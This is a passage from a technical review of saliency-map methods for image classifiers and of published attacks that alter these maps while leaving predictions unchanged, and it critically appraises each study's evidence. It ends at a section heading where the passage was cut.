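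The standard settings are 300 steps of Adam, a common gradient-descent algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.1, $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and shifts of up to three pixels. The classifier is GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014.

To check whether these restrictions work, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed their learned masks further, cut them into plain black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. This destroys fine detail, so a mask that depended on it should have stopped working. The class probabilities still fell quickly, whether the deletion used blur, noise or a constant colour. That is good evidence that the masks usually cover content the classifier needs. It is an average, though, and an individual mask could still contain artefacts. (Fong and Vedaldi also used masks to detect adversarial images.)

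### How well do the masks do?

In the most direct test of whether the regions were small, Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes around the highlighted area of each method's maps, blurred the contents and recorded how far the class probability fell. Meaningful perturbation needed the smallest boxes on average to suppress the probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. It had an advantage because it was the only method compared that optimises for suppression by blurring. Still, the test revealed some errors in other methods' maps. For example, one had highlighted a truck's back bumper, but blurring the bumper *raised* the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

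The localisation results are mixed. Fong and Vedaldi fitted boxes to maps of about 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using three rules to decide which pixels belong to the object. The value rule keeps pixels above a fraction of the map's maximum, the energy rule keeps the strongest pixels that together hold a chosen share of the total, and the mean rule keeps pixels above a multiple of the average. They tuned each rule's threshold on separate images. The table gives the error in per cent. Occlusion, in the last row, slides a patch across the image and records how much the output drops at each position.

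| Method | Value rule | Energy rule | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbation | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Input gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

The mask beats the gradient under two rules and loses under the third, so the ranking depends on the choice of rule, which has nothing to do with the classifier. The gradient also beats Grad-CAM under all three rules, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found the reverse with VGG-16. The error rates are less impressive than they look, because Dabkowski and Gal measured an error of 46.3% when they used the same centred box, covering half the image, for every image.

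In the pointing game, a method scores a hit when the strongest point of its map lies on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, meaningful perturbation scored 37.5%, the gradient 36.4%, occlusion 44.5%, and always pointing at the centre 27.9%. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method gave no clear mask for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on area and total variation. They hadn't expected strong results on either test, since the smallest region that destroys a prediction may be only part of the object, or something beside it.

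In Fong and Vedaldi's best example, a picture of the class "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon but not the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the class score fell more without the spoon. They suggest that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they checked. The mask would score lower on a localisation test because it misses the jar.

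Researchers can also use the masks to test hypotheses across many images. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that animals' faces mattered more than their feet, so they compared mask values around annotated eyes and feet in 3,558 images. The masks deleted eyes more strongly than feet in all 76 animal classes. On average, the mask values at the feet were 3.82 times those at the eyes for tigers but only 1.07 times for bison.

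### Fixing the area

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are a weakness of the method because they put on one scale a class probability, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no rule for comparing the masks.

Fong and colleagues removed the trade-off in their 2019 paper by choosing the area in advance. An extremal perturbation starts from the best mask of a given area $a$, a fraction of the image:

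$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|} \ f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of masks with a guaranteed minimum smoothness. This is a preservation game, and $f_c$ is now the class score. The researchers compute $m_a$ for several areas and report the smallest area, $a^*$, that keeps the score at a chosen level, such as the score of the intact image.

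Gradient descent can't easily hold the mask's area fixed, so the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with the sorted values of an ideal mask. For five pixels and an area of 40%, the ideal is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9) has a squared distance of 0.16 from it. Pushing this distance towards zero gives the mask the right area and drives its values towards 0 or 1. The distance is multiplied by a weight, which the researchers make as large as the computation allows, so its exact value should have little effect.

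If the search succeeds, no mask of this kind with an area smaller than $a^*$ would keep the score, but gradient descent may miss a better mask. The score also doesn't always rise with the area kept. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole picture. For areas below $a^*$, Fong and colleagues found that a larger area never gave a lower score in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. That test is easy to pass when $a^*$ is small, because they computed masks for only six areas, starting at 5%.

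In the pointing game on a larger set of COCO images, using VGG-16, the new masks scored 51.5%, against 37.7% for the gradient and 54.2% for Grad-CAM. The 2017 method was not competitive in this comparison. But fixing the area doesn't determine which of two interchangeable patches a preservation mask should keep when the area fits only one.

### Training a network to draw the masks

A separate optimisation for every image is slow. Dabkowski and Gal, who worked in parallel with Fong and Vedaldi, trained a second network that takes an image and a class and produces the mask in a single pass. They wanted one region that would win both games, so they minimised

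$$L(m) = \lambda_1\,\text{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\text{AV}(m) - \log f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)) + \lambda_3\, f_c(\Phi(x_0; 1-m))^{\lambda_4}$$

where TV is total variation and AV is the mask's average value. The third term rewards a region that is enough for recognition on its own, and the last penalises a region whose removal leaves the object recognisable. In the two-patch example this settles the arbitrary choice. A mask that keeps only the left patch leaves the right one in the remainder, where the classifier still finds it, so the best mask must include both.

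Dabkowski and Gal trained the network on 250,000 ImageNet images. They replaced deleted pixels with a blurred copy of the image half the time and with a random colour plus noise otherwise, so that the network could not adapt its masks to one kind of deletion. In early training runs, it masked the most prominent object regardless of the requested class. They therefore requested a wrong class in 30% of cases and penalised any mask the network produced.

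The finished network produces about 100 masks per second. With GoogLeNet as the classifier, its masks had a localisation error of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's.

The lower error may not mean a better explanation, however. The mask network is trained on many images, so it can learn what a dog looks like as well as what the classifier uses to recognise one. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the mask network may have its own biases. But they also see an advantage in training it, because a network that must handle all images should be less able to tailor adversarial patterns to each one.

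Żołna and colleagues found that this isn't a reliable safeguard. They trained a mask network against one fixed classifier, with an area penalty but no total-variation penalty, and it produced adversarial masks with a localisation error of 53.5%. Training it against a changing collection of classifiers lowered the error to 36.1%. They argue that masks tied to one classifier miss useful evidence. In their extreme example, every image consists of two identical halves, so one classifier may use only the left half and another only the right, with equal accuracy. Their method would mark both halves.

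This is better for finding objects, or every part of a scan that could affect a diagnosis, but worse for learning what a particular classifier relies on, because the map would highlight a half of the image that this classifier never uses. The method with the lowest localisation error in these comparisons isn't designed to explain any single model.

### How far a map depends on the settings

Meaningful perturbation requires more choices than computing a gradient, and users often make them by habit. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied these choices on 1,735 ImageNet images and compared the resulting maps. They used two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input.

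For the ordinary classifiers, the maps changed greatly as the number of optimisation steps varied from 10 to 450 (the default is 300). As the blur radius increased from 5 to the default of 10 and then to 30, the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became noisier and more scattered, while those of the robust one became smoother and more concentrated. Someone comparing the two models could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the radius.

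The starting point of the search is another such choice. Bansal and colleagues observe that Fong and Vedaldi's centred disc biases the search towards a certain type of explanation, and that many users start from random values instead. With random starts, the maps changed from one run to the next.

The robust models' maps were more stable under all three changes, and their searches converged after about 10 steps. So the instability comes partly from the classifier, not just from the search. But the robust ResNet-50 classified 56% of validation images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

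Average scores hide much of this variation. Two runs with different random starts may highlight different parts of the same image, yet score almost the same over a data set. Bansal and colleagues measured this with an insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image and tracks how fast the class probability rises. The data-set average varied 74 times as much with the number of steps as with the random start. A method can therefore have a steady benchmark score and still give a user an arbitrary map. Someone presenting a map also has some freedom to choose settings that produce a convenient one, without changing the image or the model.

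In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) try to reduce this freedom by changing how the mask is represented. They replace the grid of mask values with a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and the desired area and returns the mask value there. Extremal perturbations are optimized separately for each area, so the 5% mask and the 10% mask may cover different parts of the image. In Byra and Skibbe's method, one network produces both masks, and the region grows more smoothly as the area increases.

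The mask was still not unique. Different random starting weights sometimes produced plausible masks that did not overlap at all, much like the preservation game with two patches. Byra and Skibbe then searched for such alternatives by penalising each new mask for overlapping with earlier ones. They found that a classifier may associate a label with both the object and its usual surroundings. A set of such masks describes the classifier more fully than a single mask would.

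In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) restrict the mask much more severely. The region must be a single shape with a smooth outline and every point visible from the centre. In their main experiments, 13 numbers describe the whole mask, which is too few to encode a fine adversarial pattern. In their example, the search reached the same object from nine different starting positions.

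On 100 ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet-50, the contours did about as well as extremal perturbations at keeping the map's weight inside the annotated object, with 78% against 81%. On 100 COCO images they did better, with 60% against 51%, but with so few images the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Karimzadeh and colleagues concede that the contours capture elongated objects poorly and cannot represent holes. The contours were also slower, at 8.6 seconds per image against 6.1 for extremal perturbations and 0.1 for integrated gradients on the same graphics card.

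## Can a small change to the image redraw a gradient map while the prediction stays the same?

Input gradients have few user-chosen settings, unlike the masks in the previous section, but a change to the image too small to see can still completely alter the map. With ordinary ImageNet networks, researchers have moved the bright areas of a gradient map away from the object and made one photograph's map resemble another's, without changing the classifier's answer. The experiments differ in how much control the attacker has over the new map, and in how much of the change random noise would have caused anyway.

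### Pushing importance off the object

The classifier $f$ stays fixed throughout, so let $g(x)$ stand for its map of the image $x$. Ghorbani and colleagues look for an array $\delta$ to add to the image that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(g(x),\ g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

with the further condition that the predicted label stays the same. The condition on $\|\delta\|_\infty$ means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. In the first version of the work, Ghorbani and colleagues tried caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, where 8 is about 3% of the range.

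$D$ measures how much the map has changed, and each of the three attacks defines it differently. In the top-$k$ attack, $D$ increases as the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest lose importance. In the centre-of-mass attack, it increases as the map's centre moves, and in the third attack, it increases as a chosen region gains importance.

Every map is first divided by its sum. Otherwise, the top-$k$ attack could succeed by dimming the whole map without changing which pixels stand out.

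The search takes 300 steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by 0.5 in the direction that increases $D$, limiting the total change to the cap. With a cap of 8, a pixel value can reach its limit after 16 steps, so the rest of the search mostly rearranges the pattern of increases and decreases. At the end, the attacker picks the image with the largest $D$ among those still classified with the original label.

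Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Their main test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network. They also trained their own network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, and it reached 73% accuracy.

### How much can noise do without an attacker?

For comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added or subtracted the full $\epsilon$ at each pixel. With $\epsilon = 8$, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. The top 1,000 is about 2% of the pixels in an image of this size, so an overlap of nearly 30% is far above chance. Still, random noise can make most of the highest-ranked pixels drop out of the top 1,000, even without a deliberate attack.

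However, the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. A bright patch over a dog's head, for example, stays there, but different pixels inside it become bright. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in a map's centre of mass matched their own impression of how much the map had changed better than top-pixel overlap or rank correlation did.

Both the top-$k$ attack and the centre-of-mass attack reduced the overlap and the rank correlation much more than noise with the same cap, and the maps already changed significantly at $\epsilon = 2$. The two attacks did about equally well on these measures, but the centre-of-mass attack moved the centre further, as expected. Integrated gradients held up best by all three measures, though it could still be attacked. This fits how the method works, since it averages gradients from many images along the path, and the attacker has to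 change most of those gradients to change the average.

An attack that only has to preserve the label can still change the classifier's confidence. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their attacks did not change confidence significantly, but in one example from the first version of their paper, the confidence for a picture of hay rose from 66.2% to 99.6%. Such a large increase might be a good reason for the map to change. To show that the map can change by itself, an attacker also has to keep the output constant.

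The attack on a chosen region comes closest to letting an attacker decide what a map highlights. In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph of a trailer truck, and a perturbation with $\epsilon = 8$ moved the focus of all three methods' maps from the truck to a cloud above it. There are no average results for this attack because it needs a suitable region in each image, so its success rate is unknown.

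### Copying the map of another image

Dombrowski and colleagues set themselves a harder task, which was to match a whole map chosen in advance while keeping the classifier's entire output approximately constant. Let $t$ be the target map and $x'$ the manipulated image. They used gradient descent on $x'$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \|g(x') - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the current map and the target, summed over all pixels. The second compares the classifier's outputs for the manipulated and original images across all classes. The weight $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. If $\gamma$ is too small, the map may match the target while the prediction changes, and if it is too large, the map hardly changes.

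This loss does not limit how much the image changes, and the search only requires pixel values to stay in the valid range. Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards, visually and numerically, that the manipulated images still looked like the originals.

As with any step-by-step attack on a gradient map, the flat pieces of a ReLU network get in the way. The derivatives of an input-gradient map are the second derivatives of the class score:

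$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

Within a flat piece, these derivatives are all zero. A slightly larger change to the image might cross into another piece with a very different gradient, but the derivatives don't show where that piece is. The second term still has a useful gradient, but it only pulls the output back to its original value.

For this reason Dombrowski and colleagues, like Ghorbani and colleagues before them, computed the search direction on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. The second derivative of softplus is

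$$\frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta z/2} + e^{-\beta z/2}\right)^2}$$

which is largest at $z = 0$, where the ReLU unit would switch. With $\beta = 10$ it is 2.5 at that point and still about 2.0 at $z = 0.1$. With $\beta = 100$ it is 25 at the switching point but less than 0.005 at $z = 0.1$. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the attacker sense switches from further away, while a high $\beta$ gives maps closer to those of the real network. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search. They then tested every finished image on the original ReLU network, so the substitution is only a tool for the search and the classifier under attack is unchanged.

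Their main experiment used VGG-16 on ImageNet and six attribution methods: the input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. Pattern attribution multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. For each method, they ran the attack on 100 random images, each time taking the target map from a second random image. The search took 500 steps for integrated gradients and 1,500 for the other methods.

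For all six methods, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets. In one example, the map for a picture of a dog looked like the map for a picture of a cat. None of the classifications changed, and the median change in the output, measured over all class probabilities, was on the order of 0.001, comparable to a shift in confidence from 0.900 to 0.901. In Ghorbani and colleagues' result for the picture of hay, the classifier's growing confidence might have caused the new map, but that explanation is unlikely here because the output changed so little.

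The attack also worked on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, where Dombrowski and colleagues tested the input gradient. DenseNet-121 needed a higher $\beta$, from 30 to 300, because at lower values its softplus copy did not produce maps similar to the real ones. On CIFAR-10, they attacked layer-wise relevance propagation and showed two examples. They compared all six methods on only one network, so the evidence for the others is narrower.

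The experiment has become a standard test for new attribution methods. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) applies a targeted attack to 100 random pairs of ImageNet images with VGG-16 and keeps the class scores constant. In a picture of a goldfish, the competing methods' maps no longer showed the fish after the attack, while the map from the paper's own method still did. The paper measures how similar each manipulated map is to the original map, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues measured how similar it is to the target. A map can change greatly without coming close to the target, so low similarity to the original is weaker evidence that an attacker can control the map.

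### A gradient that flips at a corner

Two pixels are enough to show how the map can change while the output stays the same. Suppose that a classifier's score is the larger of two pixel values:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two pixels, because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0)$. The images $(1.001,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ 1.001)$ both get the score 1.001. In the first image only the first pixel affects the score, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. In the second image the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Neither pixel has changed by more than 0.001, but all of the importance has moved from the first to the second.

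The images with a score of 1.001 form a line with a right-angled corner at $(1.001,\ 1.001)$. The gradient is perpendicular to this line and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. It points right on the vertical part of the line and up on the horizontal part. Moving along the line past the corner therefore turns the gradient by 90 degrees without changing the score.

A deep network has many such corners, in a space with many more dimensions. A colour image has 150,528 values, and keeping 1,000 class scores constant imposes 1,000 conditions on them. For changes small enough that the scores respond linearly, this leaves at least 149,528 independent directions in which no score changes. An attacker can search all of these for corners.

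The number of pixels also matters, because tiny changes add up. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the change in the gradient by a first-order estimate:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient and $H$, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives. A linear classifier has $H = 0$, so no change to the image can alter its map. As the simplest classifier with a changing gradient, they take $f(x) = q(w^T x)$, a weighted sum passed through a smooth curve $q$. The slope for each pixel then changes, relative to its size, by

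$$\frac{q''(w^T x)}{q'(w^T x)}\; w^T\delta$$

If every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^T\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a weight vector of length 1 with entries of equal size, this is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives $55\epsilon$, and an ImageNet image with 150,528 values gives $388\epsilon$. The same invisible change to each value therefore has seven times the total effect in the larger image. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images harder to attack, but they used a different network for them.

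The simple classifier cannot show importance moving from one pixel to another, because its formula gives the same relative change for every pixel. The map gets brighter or darker overall but keeps its pattern, and dividing the map by its sum removes the change. To move importance between pixels, a network needs several units whose slopes change separately, as in the example with the maximum.

In the simple classifier, the direction that changes the gradient most also changes the score most, so an attack on the map would show up in the prediction. This need not hold in deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a softplus version of their network, and concluded that the two can be at right angles. When they are, an attacker can change the map without each step also tending to change the prediction.

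### A limit set by curvature

Corners are an extreme case of curvature, and Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a theorem about how far a gradient map can change. It concerns a network with softplus units and two images, $p$ and $p_0$, that get the same output for the predicted class:

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p, p_0) \ \le\ \beta\, C\; d_S(p, p_0)$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

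- $S$ is the surface of equal output, which consists of all images that get this same output for the class. In the example with two pixels it is the line with the corner.
- $n(p)$ is the normalised gradient, $\nabla f(p)/\|\nabla f(p)\|$. Dividing by the length leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged, and what remains is the direction at right angles to $S$.
- $d_S(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest route from $p_0$ to $p$ that stays on $S$.
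- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature of $S$ near the two images, ignoring its sign. A principal curvature gives the rate at which $n$ turns per unit of distance along the surface. On a circle of radius $r$ it is $1/r$, so a tighter bend has a higher curvature.
- $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus units, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

The proof first bounds the Hessian of a softplus network, using the network's weights and the factor of $\beta$ in each second derivative. This bound limits the curvature of $S$. Along the path from $p_0$ to $p$, the normalised gradient turns at a rate of at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$, so its total change is at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the length of the path.

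The theorem also assumes that the gradient never becomes shorter than some positive length near the two images. Without this condition, a tiny change to a nearly vanishing gradient could turn it in any direction. The part of $S$ near the images must also be in one piece, so that a route through it connects them.

Replacing the ReLU unit with softplus in the example with the maximum rounds off the corner, and the two images still get equal scores. The largest curvature is then about $0.71\beta$. The table gives the gradient at $(1.001,\ 1)$, the change in the normalised gradient between the two images, and the limit from the theorem's first inequality.

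| $\beta$ | Gradient at the first image | Change in the normalised gradient | Limit from the curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.41 | more than 10 |

At low $\beta$ the two images have almost the same map, and the limit is nearly exact. At high $\beta$ the gradient flips, as in the ReLU network, and the limit rises above 2, where it no longer restricts anything because two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2. In a ReLU network $\beta$ is effectively infinite. Because lowering $\beta$ lowers the limit, Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing as a remedy.

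Distance also has to be measured along the surface. If $S$ winds back and forth, two images can have similar pixel values but be far apart along it, and the theorem then allows their maps to differ a lot even if the curvature is moderate.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses a single-layer model and similarly concludes that the curvature of the score function controls how much both the input gradient and integrated gradients can vary. Neither result covers every method that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked. Their theorem covers only the gradient. They expect similar results to hold for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, but left that extension to future work.

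### Can an attacker reach every map?

Dombrowski and colleagues write that explanations "can be manipulated arbitrarily", and Sarpong and Commey repeat the claim in their survey. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only gives an upper bound on how much a map can change. Low curvature guarantees that a map is stable. High curvature removes that guarantee, but an attacker may still be unable to produce the map they want.

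The slightest change to the image can flip the gradient map in the two-pixel example, but an attacker can't turn it into an arbitrary map. Away from ties, the only possible maps are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so no image produces a map in which the first pixel is twice as important as the second. Every ReLU network has a milder form of this restriction, because it has one gradient for each of its flat pieces and the number of pieces is finite, though vast. An attacker can at best find a piece whose gradient is close to the target.

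Counting conditions does not guarantee a solution either. Matching a full gradient exactly would impose as many conditions as the image has values, and keeping the output the same would add more. Whether a good approximation exists near a given photograph depends on the network and can only be determined by experiment.

The experiments are strong evidence for one kind of target, the network's own map of another photograph, which was used in all 100 runs per method. Some image can certainly produce such a map, and it shares the general texture of the network's other maps. A target that no photograph would produce is a harder test. Dombrowski and colleagues give one example, a manipulated map that displays the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". It shows that an attacker can choose targets well beyond natural maps, but not how often such targets would fail.

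This weaker conclusion is still worrying for most practical purposes. Someone could mislead a doctor about a scan using a plausible map of a different scan, without being able to produce every possible map. The evidence is strongest for this kind of manipulation.

### An attack that needs only predictions and maps

The attacks so far require the network's weights and hundreds of steps. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's predictions and maps and alters the image in a single step, but the attacker cannot control what the new map looks like.

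The attack starts by finding the class that the classifier ranks second for the image. If a dog's picture has "cat" in second place, the attacker looks through a collection of cat pictures for the one that the classifier labels "cat" with the most confidence. The attacker then computes that picture's map and selects the entries with the highest positive values. At those positions, and in those colour channels, a little of the cat picture goes into the dog picture:

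$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the cat picture and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the blend. With $\alpha = 0.03$, a value of 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture gives 197. Values range from 0 to 255, so none can change by more than 7.65 at this strength, which is just within the largest cap that Ghorbani and colleagues used. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the strongest blend in the experiments, a value can change by up to 38, and the difference may be visible.

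Pesce and colleagues tested the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on ImageNet. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several reference images. They used ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They drew images from 500 classes and attacked each image with three pictures from its second-ranked class. The table shows the average change in the map at $\alpha = 0.03$, as a percentage of the original map's total, next to the change caused by Gaussian noise.

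| Network | Map | Share of positive entries blended | Attack | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | input gradient | 1% | 24.9 | 22.2 |
| ResNet-18 | input gradient | 20% | 56.4 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 1% | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 20% | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | input gradient | 1% | 22.3 | 8.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | input gradient | 20% | 57.7 | 30.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 1% | 25.9 | 11.0 |
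| ViT-B/16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 20% | 88.6 | 41.1 |

For the vision transformer, the attack changed the maps at least about twice as much as noise did. For ResNet-18, the attack's advantage was small, and with DeepLIFT SHAP, noise changed the maps more than the attack did when the attacker blended only 1% or 5% of the entries. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms noise at equal $\alpha$, but that claim is too strong for these cases. Noise also left the images slightly more similar to the originals than the attack did, so the comparison favours the attack a little.

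The percentages are hard to interpret because the measure is an L1 distance, which also counts changes in a map's overall strength. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this by dividing each map by its sum.

The procedure does not hold the prediction fixed, but the prediction changed little at low $\alpha$. With 20% of the entries blended at $\alpha = 0.03$, ResNet-18's confidence in its original class changed by about 1.5 percentage points on average for the input gradient, well above the change of about 0.001 in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment. At the strongest settings, confidence changed by up to 16.8 points, so this is a looser test of whether the prediction "stays the same".

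Choosing pictures from the second-ranked class seems to help. In a test on CIFAR-10, they changed the map at least as much as pictures from any other class. The attack's main practical advantage is that someone who can upload images to a service that returns predictions and heatmaps could carry it out without knowing anything about the network.

### Maps from models that match images with text

In the most recent test, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks heatmaps from CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and texts into vectors. CLIP classifies an image by finding the text, such as "bench" or "cat", whose vector is closest to the image's vector. It also produces a vector for each patch of the image, and the heatmap shows how similar each patch's vector is to the text's vector. Computing these maps requires no derivatives, so the attack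 extends the evidence to another type of map but provides little evidence about input gradients.

Babadi and Karimipour's attack, X-Shift, changes the image so that selected patches become more similar to a text the attacker chooses. In one example the model still predicts "bench" while the map shifts towards "ground". One part of the loss raises the similarity of the top patches to the target text and lowers it for the others, and another preserves the prediction for the whole image. Further terms make the target text the best match in each patch and keep the map from becoming diffuse. Babadi and Karimipour say that the attack requires no access to the model's parameters, but it uses gradients with respect to the image, which someone without the parameters would not normally have. This makes little difference for CLIP, since its weights are public.

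They tested three sizes of CLIP on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. They measured the intersection over union of the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, so a lower value means a larger shift. If both maps contribute the same number of patches, this value also determines the share of top patches that stayed in place, which the last column shows.

| Data set | Intersection over union | Top patches that stayed |
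|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | about 62–71% |
| COCO | 0.56–0.61 | about 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | about 84–93% |

These shifts are partial, and on Flickr30k most of the top patches did not move, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated". Attacks made for one version of CLIP had less effect on the others, with overlaps of 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the targeted version.

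Babadi and Karimipour also report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004 in these tests. A shift of that size could still change the prediction, because in a separate comparison on two COCO cases, conventional attacks flipped CLIP's prediction with maximum probability changes of 0.0014 to 0.0061. X-Shift kept both predictions in that comparison, changing no probability by more than 0.0003 with pixel changes capped at 4/255. The overlap of top patches fell to 0.23 in one case and 0.50 in the other.

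A test of the attack's components raises a more serious doubt about how much of the shift in the top patches comes from deliberate steering and how much would follow from any perturbation of this kind. The overlap was 0.79 with the full loss, 0.82 with only the part that targets the map, and 0.72 without that part but with the protection of the prediction. Lower values mean larger shifts, so the map moved most without the part meant to move it. Babadi and Karimipour read these numbers the other way round and describe 0.82 as the strongest shift. Including the map-targeting part did slightly raise the similarity to the target text, from 0.236 to 0.241.

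The paper also shows shifted maps from Score-CAM, which weights a network's feature maps by their effect on the score; RISE, which averages the scores of many randomly masked images; and a gradient-based method. It provides only pictures for these methods, not measurements. Babadi and Karimipour consider such maps diffuse and unreliable for CLIP even on unaltered images, so a visible change in them is weak evidence that the attack transfers.

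## Can a learned mask be steered too?

Fong and Vedaldi found some evidence that masks could expose tampering. They altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then computed a mask for each wrong label. These masks looked abnormal compared with those of clean images. A second network, trained on the masks of 4,000 images, distinguished altered images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy on 1,000 others, and was much less accurate with maps from other methods. When Fong and Vedaldi deleted the masked region from 5,000 altered images, the first network's original label returned to first place in 40.64% of them and was in the top five for all of them.

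The attacker in this test targeted only the prediction. Zhang and colleagues had an attacker target the mask as well, and found that a small change to an image can control the prediction and, to a large extent, the mask.

### Steering the result of a search

The attack looks for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ -\log f_{c}(x') + \lambda\,\|g(x') - t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

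Here $c$ is a wrong class the attacker chooses, $f_c$ is its probability, $t$ is the target map, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The cap $\epsilon$ is 0.031 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

For a gradient map, the attacker can use the chain rule to compute how $g(x')$ responds to each pixel, once a smooth function stands in for ReLU. A learned mask is harder because it is itself the result of a search:

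$$g(x') = \arg\min_m\ \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x')$$

where $\ell_{\text{map}}$ is the cost that meaningful perturbation minimises. The problem therefore has two levels. The outer search adjusts the image, and every adjustment changes the inner search that produces the mask. Running the inner search to the end after each adjustment would be slow, and the attacker would still need to know how its end point depends on the image.

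Suppose, for a simple case, that the mask is a single number $m$ and the cost is $\frac{1}{2}sm^2 + 0.1(1-m)$, where $s$ is the strength of the evidence in the image. The best mask is $m = 0.1/s$, which is 0.5 when $s = 0.2$. Strengthening the evidence lowers $m$, so the method highlights the region more. A real network has no such formula, but the attacker can take one step of the mask search,

$$m' = m - \xi\,(sm - 0.1)$$

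and compute how $m'$ depends on $s$. The answer is $-\xi m$, which has the right sign, so a single step already shows which way to change the image. With a step size $\xi$ of 5 it even matches the true rate of −2.5.

Zhang and colleagues use the same idea on whole images. They alternate between improving the mask for the current image and changing the image so that the next update moves the mask closer to the target. Their mathematical justification assumes that the objective function is smooth and that each image has only one locally best mask. They admit that the first assumption isn't strictly true, and the second is doubtful because masks can depend heavily on the starting point, so the case for the attack rests on the experiments.

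### Wrong answers with ordinary-looking maps

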